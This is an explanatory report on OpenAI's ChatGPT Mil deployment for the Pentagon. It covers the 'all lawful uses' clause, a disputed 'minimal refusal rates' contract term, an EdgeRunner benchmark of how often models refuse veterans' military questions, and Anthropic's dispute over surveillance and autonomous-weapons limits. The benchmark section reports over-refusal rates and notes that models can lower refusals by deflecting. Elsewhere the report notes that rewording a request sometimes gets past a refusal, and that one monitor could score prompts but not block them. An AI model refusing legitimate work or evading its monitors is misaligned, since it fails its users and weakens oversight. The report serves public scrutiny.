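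Other rules might still prevent the analyst from going ahead. An analyst at an intelligence agency has to follow the procedures under Executive Order 12333, which restrict what the agency may collect and keep about Americans. The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, so a list of phones at a protest would be legally riskier than a list of phones near a missile site. But no statute plainly forbids the Pentagon from buying location data and identifying the people in it.

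If the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that the program is lawful, the clause permits it, and OpenAI can't cite its privacy rules. Trump's ban on "unlawful surveillance" doesn't help, because it's unclear whether this surveillance is unlawful. Anthropic's worry about mass surveillance, which Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* discusses at length, is largely about cases like this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's position that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because an agency may want broad permission without having a particular use in mind.

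A judge might disagree with the Pentagon's lawyers, but a case would have to reach court first. The people on the list would probably never learn they were on it, and American courts usually dismiss surveillance lawsuits from people who can't show they were watched. An inspector general or a congressional committee could investigate if someone told them about the list.

In the last example, an officer at a regional command wants forty social media posts that appear to come from residents of a foreign country and urge their government to reject a Chinese-built port. OpenAI's policy bars using its services for deceit, and the posts work only if they deceive readers about who wrote them.

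American law is fairly permissive about propaganda abroad. The Fourth Amendment covers searches and doesn't restrict such propaganda. Covert action, meaning a secret American attempt to influence conditions in another country, normally requires a written finding by the president. But the statute exempts traditional military activities, and in 2019 Congress declared that these include clandestine military operations in the information environment. The Pentagon may not spend money on propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has specifically authorised it. That limit is hard to apply on social media, where Americans may also see posts meant for foreign audiences.

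The clause would therefore probably permit the posts if the officer had the proper approvals. Commanders and their lawyers would settle any doubt about whether the operation was military or was likely to reach Americans. The congressional defence committees receive regular briefings on clandestine information operations, which provide some outside scrutiny. Foreign readers who were deceived by the posts would have no practical way to object.

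In the mortar example, the clause removes a restriction that few people would miss, and an outsider can still challenge the Pentagon. In the other two examples, OpenAI's policy was stricter than the law, and the people affected would be unlikely to find out about the use. A supplier that runs its own monitoring might notice it, but under the clause the supplier would have to show that the use was illegal, not just that it broke the usage policy.

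### Oversight that someone has to justify

Under an ordinary usage policy, a customer who wants to do something it forbids has to ask for an exception. Tillipman objects that a contract starting from "any lawful use" instead makes the supplier argue for every limit. Oversight then, Tillipman writes, "becomes something that must be justified, negotiated, and then defended operationally".

Tillipman adds that a supplier's objection would usually come too late. The government decides what is lawful and acts on its decision, and under ordinary federal contracts a supplier that disagrees typically has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. A ruling may take months or years. Many AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon uses for prototypes and which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. Under those agreements, the supplier has only the dispute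 procedures it negotiated. Suppliers may be able to end the contract, but that would not undo what the government had already done.

*Governance as a “Blocker”* similarly argues that Hegseth's memo as a whole turns governance into a "negotiable exception". It also argues that "any lawful use" language leaves the government to manage risks that suppliers used to share, just as the Pentagon is losing experienced procurement staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts.

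One can argue that the clause removes only a private company's check, because, as Tillipman accepts, the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes apply to the government whatever its contracts contain. This argument is strong for the mortar notice, which procurement law covers thoroughly, but weak for the location data, where the law has a gap and OpenAI's policy was one of the few restrictions. In the memo that removed the suppliers' rules, Hegseth also gave the Barrier Removal Board the power to waive the Pentagon's own rules.

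Tillipman wants answers from Congress and the courts, and does not conclude that companies should fill the gap. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that the government's more serious failure is buying AI without securing enough transparency or audit rights.

The Pentagon does not seem to have answered Tillipman directly. Hegseth came closest in his January speech, quoted by Inside Government Contracts, when he defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department employs "securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". Trump added in NSPM-11 that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. Both men promised that the government would obey the law, but Tillipman's complaint is that the government also decides what obeying the law means when the law is unclear.

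## How often the model may refuse: a disputed document and a benchmark

An "all lawful uses" clause stops OpenAI from objecting to a lawful request, but ChatGPT can still refuse it. A customer who wants fewer refusals has to ask for them separately. The Pentagon did so in draft contract language, asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language, but neither side has published the signed contract.

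### The papers released to The Intercept

The language became public on 8 September 2026, when The Intercept reported on documents it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept posted the two most important documents online. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, hosts the wider set.

One of the two is a version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract labelled P00003, which in the Pentagon's usual numbering means the third modification. Officials blacked out much of it, but the legible part of the list of what OpenAI had to deliver includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The definition quoted by The Intercept says that OpenAI builds mission models for national security work and that they "have minimal refusal rates".

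The definition includes no number, and the legible text doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

The other paper is a form that OpenAI and the government signed on Friday 6 February 2026. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The GenAI.mil announcement followed on Monday.

The form shows that OpenAI agreed to an amendment numbered P00003, but the two documents together don't prove that it accepted the clause. A draft would naturally carry the same number as the final amendment, so the two sides could have signed a P00003 with different wording from the one the Pentagon released.

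### Confirmation, withdrawal and denial

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When its reporter checked whether the version with the refusal clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the Pentagon's lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into the matter.

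Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then contacted The Intercept and said there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. He suggested the document could be a draft but wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full account of how freedom of information officers had picked the wrong document, how the department had cleared it and how its lawyers had then confirmed it. He also said he would look into sharing the right version, but then stopped replying.

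Days later the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon does not seem to have published the correct version in the three months since.

OpenAI's denial was broader. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an early draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

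Bliss's statement, which uses the word "active", could be true even if P00003 contained the phrase. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement again on 27 February, so P00003 could have been in force for three weeks and no longer count as active. Evans said "never", which also covers earlier versions, so his statement was false if the clause was in the version OpenAI signed on 6 February.

OpenAI's account is probably right, but far from certain. Evans made a specific claim that a single document could disprove, while the government's lawyer was promising to release that document. The claim also fits what Albergotti reported in February, long before anyone was asking about this clause: that the Pentagon would get ChatGPT with its standard guardrails.

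On the other hand, the officers who selected the document, the officials who cleared it and a lawyer who was asked about this point would all have had to miss the mistake. The government changed its account only after OpenAI had heard about the document. If a correct version exists, the Pentagon could have ended the argument months ago by releasing the page with the definition.

The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles, and it disclosed the lawsuit in its report. The lawsuit is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but it has little bearing on wording that comes from the government's papers.

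Evans accepts that the Pentagon proposed the clause, even if OpenAI never agreed to it. Officials were already asking AI companies for "all lawful uses". They would have had little reason to write a separate term about refusals if they had expected that phrase to cover refusals.

### What "minimal" might mean

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She told The Intercept that the idea of special guardrails for national security was worrying in itself.

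Khlaaf's reading is reasonable if "safeguards" means what developers have trained into the model, since such training teaches a model to handle dangerous requests mainly by refusing them. It goes too far if the word also covers filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw the service, because OpenAI could keep all of those even if the model almost never refused. The quoted definition doesn't mention these other measures.

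The Pentagon's wording does not distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones. Taken literally, it would count a refusal to help with a war crime against OpenAI's models just as much as a refusal to summarise a storage manual for an ammunition officer. Officials may well have meant only to get rid of mistaken refusals, such as the one over the manual.

OpenAI says some refusals are deliberate. Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". He was speaking about OpenAI's tools in general and did not mention GenAI.mil.

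### Mission models and the ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff may never use a mission model. OpenAI offered ChatGPT on GenAI.mil as a finished product for office work, while the mission models were for the company to test and refine on national security problems. They sound more like the custom models that OpenAI was already offering to some national security agencies, according to DefenseScoop.

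The rest of the prototype contract also suggests uses well beyond compliance checklists. According to The Intercept, all four AI companies' agreements contain language about refining their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

The two tasks may still fall under one agreement, since the 2025 contract covered back-office work as well as warfighting. The timing also fits, because the parties signed an expanded amendment on a Friday and announced GenAI.mil the following Monday. GenAI.mil could also be one of the deliverables that the Pentagon added in later versions of the contract, because it blacked out their descriptions.

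The contract's entry on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement by a year, to 15 June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. It does not show which tasks were added or what the amendments said about refusals.

The mission models and the GenAI.mil deployment seem most likely to be separate tasks, possibly within the same contract. If so, any promise OpenAI made about the mission models would not automatically apply to ChatGPT. Nothing published so far rules out that OpenAI put a mission model inside ChatGPT Mil, but this is less likely because the service opened with a model from OpenAI's general range.

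### 221 questions from Army veterans

No figures for how often ChatGPT Mil refuses requests seem to be public. The closest substitute is a March 2026 benchmark by EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models for military use. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models, including six from OpenAI, and three of EdgeRunner's own.

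US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions without help from AI. The main author spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The firm wanted realistic questions that soldiers of different ranks and in different kinds of work would commonly ask. It also wanted ones that current models were likely to refuse, so the set is deliberately unrepresentative of military work as a whole.

To score the answers, the team ran a program that searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If the program found one, another language model classified the response. It counted as a refusal if the tested model had declined for safety or policy reasons, and as a deflection if the model had stayed vague or changed the subject. A separate category covered cases where the model lacked the information.

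The team counted blank responses separately because it assumed that filters around the model had caused them. FitzGerald and colleagues say such filters are much easier to change or remove than the model's own behaviour.

The team searched for phrases because using the judge alone had given worse results. The judge marked many full answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the violent content had triggered its own safety training.

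The method may also undercount refusals. A response with none of the listed phrases would not have gone to the judge, so a vague one presumably counted as an answer. The scores don't measure whether the answers were correct. The team compared three different judges and found that each pair agreed at least 98.6% of the time, which suggests the judging was consistent. However, it had not yet checked the judges against a full set of human labels, and all three could share the same mistake.

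These are the results for the best-known models from the four companies with Pentagon prototype contracts, as percentages of the veterans' questions:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
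| Grok 4 (xAI) | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 answered about nine of 221 questions, or about 4%, which is within the range of 1.5% to 12.5% for OpenAI's other five models. DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, answered 66.7%, the most of any public model.

The percentages depend a lot on the questions. The team also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. GPT-5.2 answered 15.9% of those, while the other three models in the table answered more than half. On a further set of 1,047 questions, which an OpenAI model had generated from a list of military topics, GPT-5.2 answered 2.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 6.4%. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this last set simplistic, and some of its questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary details. GPT-5.2 came last of the four on every set, so its low ranking is fairly reliable, but the other models'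 rates are much less reliable.

EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells an alternative to general-purpose models, and the paper ends by arguing for specialised military ones. Outside researchers can't easily check whether the veterans' questions are as common as the firm believes, because the set it offers on request contains 1,047 AI-generated questions, not the veterans' own.

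Still, the firm published an unfavorable result for its own model, EdgeRunner 20B, which it had tuned for military tasks from a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI's original refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7%. Tuning a model for military work evidently does little to reduce refusals unless the developers also target them. OpenAI's description of the GenAI.mil product as a "custom version" is therefore weak evidence that it refuses less.

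The 95.2% figure should not be applied to ChatGPT Mil. EdgeRunner tested public models available by early 2026, mostly through developer interfaces. ChatGPT Mil opened at the end of August with a newer model, and OpenAI may have given it standing instructions about who its users are.

Small differences in set-up can greatly change how often a model answers. In the team's tests of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the variant that reasons before responding answered 16.6% of the veterans' questions, compared with 58.1% for the variant without reasoning.

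### A permissive contract with a strict model

The companies' positions on the Pentagon's contract terms did not match how often their models refused questions in EdgeRunner's test. In February OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" while Anthropic was still holding out for limits in its contract, yet Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine times as many of the veterans' questions as GPT-5.2. Google and xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's clause, and their models scored about the same as Anthropic's.

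Contracts usually limit uses, such as mass surveillance, whereas a model responds to the wording of a request, often without any sign of who is asking. A company can therefore permit a wide range of uses and still train a cautious model, or restrict uses and train a less cautious one. EdgeRunner's questions mostly tested the models' caution, since the refusals that worried the firm concerned violence, terrorism and military technology.

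A strict model is weak reassurance for people who want limits on military AI. OpenAI needs the Pentagon's agreement to change the contract, but it can usually make a model more permissive in an ordinary update, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. A new model might also refuse more than the last one, and "all lawful uses" alone would give the Pentagon little ground for complaint.

A clause about refusal rates would strengthen the Pentagon's position, but "minimal" would be hard to enforce without an agreed set of questions and a way of scoring the answers. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 95.2% of the veterans' questions and 80.5% of the AI-written variations on them. A supplier could also lower its refusal rate by deflecting more questions, though a soldier who gets generalities is hardly better off than one who gets a refusal. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, deflected 21.3% of the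 veterans' questions. According to The Intercept, the prototype contracts allowed the Pentagon to share its own benchmark data with the companies, so officials may have had a particular test in mind.

The effect of these refusals on GenAI.mil depends on how often staff ask such questions, and there is no public figure for that. Suppose, for illustration, that staff send 10,000 requests and 100 of them (1%) resemble the veterans' questions. If ChatGPT refused 95% of those and answered everything else, it would refuse 95 requests, or about 1% of the total.

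That would be a minor nuisance for the Pentagon as a whole, and it may be an overestimate because people mainly use the platform for paperwork. But the 95 refusals would not be spread evenly. A payroll clerk might never see one, while a bomb disposal instructor preparing a lesson could be refused nearly every time.

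## What "unclassified use" limits in practice

Keeping ChatGPT on unclassified networks restricts what information staff may give it, but not what they may ask it to do. A logistics officer can use it to plan a convoy schedule, and an analyst can use it to profile a foreign journalist, as long as neither enters classified information.

War plans, intelligence reports and target lists are usually classified, so an officer isn't allowed to paste them into ChatGPT Mil, even if OpenAI's contract would allow the request and the model would answer it. Rewording the request, which sometimes gets around a model's refusal, doesn't lift this restriction.

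The limit to unclassified use depends partly on users, because anyone who knows a secret can type it into an unclassified computer. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that once such information is in the system, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean".

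### Controlled information and Impact Level 5

Unclassified information can still be withheld from the public. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines CUI as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The information must also be created or possessed by the government or someone acting for it. A bid containing a manufacturer's confidential prices is probably CUI, but a published press release is not.

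The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. According to DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Impact Level 2 is for information approved for public release, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 5 (IL5) is for CUI and "national security systems", and Level 6 is for classified information up to secret. CUI belongs at Level 5 rather than Level 4 if its owner, a law or another regulation requires stronger protection, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a website that reproduces Pentagon security requirements.

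The Pentagon accredited ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The accreditation is based on how well the system protects data and doesn't mean that the work done on it is harmless. IL5 also covers unclassified national security systems, which by law include some that commanders use to direct forces. ChatGPT Mil may not be cleared for those systems, since the Department of War mentioned only CUI in its launch release.

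### What the separate version protects

ChatGPT Mil differs from the commercial service in its government cloud, its security testing before release and its handling of data.

OpenAI's promise not to train on GenAI.mil data covers its "public or commercial models". Commercial chatbots often store what users type and add it to their training data, which had been a major worry for Pentagon security officials, according to Breaking Defense. A model trained on a document may later reproduce parts of it to other users. Read strictly, the promise still allows OpenAI to use GenAI.mil data to train models that only the government uses, such as the mission models in its prototype contract. The company did not address that possibility in its announcement.

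These measures protect the Pentagon's information from outsiders, but they don't protect a person whose details an analyst enters, because the Pentagon can still read the answer.

A secure system may also encourage people to share too much. Tyler Saltsman, founder of EdgeRunner AI, told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that even on a military website people paste in planning details, internal emails or tactics to get a better answer. Saltsman sells a rival product, but his concern is reasonable. Several unclassified documents can together reveal a secret, and a chatbot that summarises thirty files at once makes this more likely to happen by accident.

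### Permitted tasks and personal data

OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe ChatGPT Mil as a tool for paperwork. OpenAI advertised it in February for policy summaries and contracting drafts, and also listed research, planning and "mission support". An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command, which defends North America, might use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. Vincent also mentions travel forms.

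A person familiar with ChatGPT's uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it in personnel, logistics and contracting.

The services' data rules were initially stricter than the network required. In January 2026, the Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* allowed CUI on GenAI.mil but prohibited personally identifiable information and protected health information. A Navy memo that month had the same ban, according to ExecutiveGov, and Military Times still described the Navy's ban as current when ChatGPT Mil opened. Many kinds of personal information count as CUI, so the two services were excluding data that IL5 might have covered.

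The Marine Corps has apparently relaxed its ban since then. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an administrative guide for Marines, describes a data authorisation dated 29 November 2026 that permits 36 categories of personal information, including Social Security numbers, biometrics, home addresses, religious preference, race and law enforcement information. Health records and classified material remain prohibited, but "medical information" is on the permitted list, which may confuse users. No other source seems to have reported the change, and it is unclear whether the rest of the Navy has adopted it.

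If the guide is right, the change matters for cases like the purchased phone location data discussed earlier. Under the January order, a Marine analyst could not have given the model a list of names and home addresses. The analyst could still have asked it for a program to match phones to addresses and run that program elsewhere, because the order restricted the data users could enter, not the tasks they could request. Under the November authorisation, the analyst could enter the names and addresses too.

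### No published ban on combat

When ChatGPT Mil launched, unnamed OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power.

No published term seems to restrict ChatGPT to non-combat work. OpenAI didn't mention combat in its February announcement. In the launch release, the Pentagon listed the work that ChatGPT Mil supports without excluding anything, and called the product "tailored to warfighter needs". The Marine Corps order covers data, devices and responsibility for errors, but not missions. OpenAI's usual ban on weapons use comes closest, but the "all lawful uses" term probably overrides at least part of it.

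The unpublished contract seems unlikely to contain a combat exclusion. An exclusion would conflict with the Pentagon's insistence on lawful use without further limits, and OpenAI would have had good reason to tell its critics about it. The officials were more likely describing a shared preference, which either side could abandon without breaching the contract.

OpenAI's technical argument is also a weak safeguard, because a staff officer planning an operation from a headquarters in Florida has a connection even when a soldier under fire in the same operation has none.

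In June, before ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil, Emil Michael said that "at this level" the department was talking about "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command", according to DefenseScoop. Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East. Michael was describing the users he had in mind, but his remark doesn't prohibit anyone else from using the platform. He compared its rules to those for a web browser, where staff can search for things even though department policies forbid it.

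### Orders, manuals and research on people

Even a binding ban on combat use would not settle which tasks count as combat. In May the Pentagon told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise set in Southern Command's area, which covers most of Latin America. An operations order tells units what to do, when and with what support. A real one would normally be classified and so belong on another network, but the exercise let officers practise writing one with the same kind of tool.

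An Army brigade used language models even closer to simulated fighting during an exercise in Louisiana in April, though it is unclear whether the tools ran on GenAI.mil. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The brigade could issue a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, within half an hour of receiving orders from its division. Bell said the battalions had their own orders ready 72 hours ahead and used the time to rehearse and add obstacles. He said their defence held.

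But the brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Bell said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He is one commander describing one exercise, but his account suggests that faster paperwork can affect a battle even if no one uses the model to choose a plan.

Other unclassified writing has slower effects. Army field manual writers at Fort Leavenworth use GenAI.mil to find patterns in reports and adjust their prose, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. Soldiers learn how to fight from these manuals, so an uncaught mistake could spread much further than one in a memo.

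Research on people is harder to police because the sources may all be public. The Marine Corps order lists web sources and a "deep research" mode among the platform's features. An officer could ask for a profile of a foreign port official, including debts and family ties, drawn from newspapers and company registers. The profile could be ordinary preparation for a meeting or help someone put pressure on the official. None of the sources would be classified, but the officer could later copy the profile to a secret network, where other staff might use it in an operation.

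Restricting ChatGPT Mil to unclassified use makes it much harder to use the tool directly on secret targeting data, but does little to limit preparatory work or public-source research on people.

### Mixed reviews and invented sources

The best public evidence of what staff thought of the platform comes from December 2025, when Gemini was its only model and DefenseScoop interviewed current and former personnel, most of them anonymously. An infantry corporal had written whole standard operating procedures with Gemini's help and said it covered points he had not considered. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the Army had received, if not the best.

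Others were less impressed. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, but they lacked military doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for. A defence official called its default use of stored web pages "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn this off, but nobody had trained them to.

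Some users worried about risk assessments for rifle ranges and weather analyses for drone flights, where an unnoticed mistake could injure someone. These interviews can't show how common errors are, and they don't cover ChatGPT Mil.

The Pentagon has since expanded training. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list, though this was only about 3% of the users he claimed. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that by September staff could take free courses on each model.

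Training may not eliminate overconfidence. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the systems can be "quite unreliable" and that people may trust them too much. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes Army doctrine, told Task & Purpose that the most common error he and his colleagues see is an invented source. He gave the example of a nonexistent 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in *Military Review*, an Army journal.

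McMahan said his team looks up such references because "I'm paid to check it". The Marine Corps order requires every user to do the same and holds them accountable for whatever they produce. The requirement is sensible, but it works better for a professional manual writer than for a clerk who used the chatbot because they had no time to read the documents.

### From 200 hours to five

Michael told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that staff could load their papers into the platform and produce a draft of a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He was imagining what a typical user might say, not citing a measurement, and he didn't say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

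The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). If the 195-hour saving held for every report, it would free 273,000 hours, roughly the annual work of 130 full-time staff, which is modest for an organisation of three million people. An invented figure in one of those reports, meanwhile, could mislead the lawmakers who oversee the military.

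In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, described a short-staffed team that used the platform for a report to Congress. About a week later, the team told him the report was their best in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, and that judgment came from the team that wrote it.

In testimony about the XVIII Airborne Corps reported by Military Times, the Pentagon said nine writers finished the order in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. This estimate comes from the department promoting the platform, and the testimony as reported included no assessment of the order's quality.

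These accounts make it plausible that GenAI.mil saves time on first drafts, but they are much weaker evidence that the finished work is as good. Glassman himself doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors.

### No published audit or error rate

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published audit or inspector general's review of GenAI.mil, and no measured error rate for any of its models.

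According to Rogelberg, the GAO warned in March about AI and privacy across the federal government but did not assess GenAI.mil. In November 2024, a year before the platform opened, the Pentagon's inspector general found that CDAO still had work to do on its strategy and policy before it could govern AI effectively. The inspector general said it would consider later evaluating how the office buys and develops AI products.

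The inspector general returned to the subject on 29 June 2026, but only to follow up on recommendations from five earlier evaluations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the notice that opened the review, lists the 2024 findings, two advisories on quantum technology, and classified reports on language tools and on Maven, a military targeting system. It does not list GenAI.mil, although the office reserved the right to change its objectives. If the office added GenAI.mil, the XVIII Airborne Corps order would be a good place to start, because evaluators could compare it with orders that staff had written without AI.

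## What Anthropic refused, and what Google and xAI accepted

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil. Like OpenAI, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usual rules for the military, but insisted on keeping two. By the following spring the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did, with little public argument.

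### Two exceptions

The most detailed public account of the talks is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of the account comes from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government mostly did not dispute. Pentagon officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft clauses from December 2025 until early March.

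Amodei described the exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026. He opposed "mass domestic surveillance" but supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

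These exceptions would have let the Pentagon do most of what OpenAI's ordinary policy forbids. A contracting officer could have used Claude to draft a notice for mortar rounds. An officer could have used it to write fake social media posts for a foreign audience, since neither exception covers deceiving people abroad. Claude could also have ranked targets for a commander who then approved each strike.

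An analyst who wanted to match purchased phone locations to Americans' names would have had more trouble. That use is close to Amodei's example of what he wanted to prevent, though whether it was barred might depend on how many phones count as "mass" surveillance.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies' contracts cast doubt on such limits. Anthropic's prototype agreement, like its competitors', mentioned "autonomous systems". But that phrase also covers unarmed machines. Amodei said he had offered to help the Pentagon with research on making autonomous weapons more reliable. Anthropic objected to using today's models in such weapons, but it did not object to the weapons ever being developed.

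### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic was already doing more sensitive military work than OpenAI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses.

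A lack of security clearance did not keep Claude off GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 Claude was also authorised for Impact Level 5, the level ChatGPT Mil reached the following year.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

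Anthropic could not enforce those two bans by technical means. Its commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

The Intercept notes, as one consequence of this arrangement, that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

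Anthropic had also made its models more accommodating for government customers. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside suppliers to fix this. Lin attributed the refusals to the agency using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, which implies that Claude Gov would have refused less.

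In February 2026 Anthropic was thus relying on two written rules, while OpenAI, if Semafor was right, was relying on its standard model's guardrails.

### Why Anthropic would not rely on the law

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. His example was the government's purchase of Americans' data without a warrant. Few agencies could afford to have people piece together millions of such records, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, in his words, "automatically and at massive scale".

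He also gave Michael a more technical reason, that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", so even an analyst with a lawful purpose could get more than they asked for.

He wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons need did not exist. He accepted that these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

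The exception for weapons could therefore, in principle, lapse as models improve. Better models would make the surveillance problem worse, because they could combine records more effectively. Congress could help by restricting data purchases, but Amodei also called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which suggests he would object to it even under a new statute.

### The Pentagon's reply

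According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Pentagon officials said the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. This position does not depend on the department wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on 26 February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Common Dreams reports that he called the contrary account "fake".

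If so, writing the two bans into a contract would seem to have restricted the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon may have refused on principle, since granting exceptions to one supplier would invite others to ask for their own. It and Anthropic may also have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggests.

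Parnell said mass surveillance was illegal, while Amodei said some of it was legal. Both could be right if Parnell did not count buying and combining commercial records as surveillance. In that case, "all lawful uses" would permit what Anthropic was trying to stop, and the Pentagon could do it without breaking a promise.

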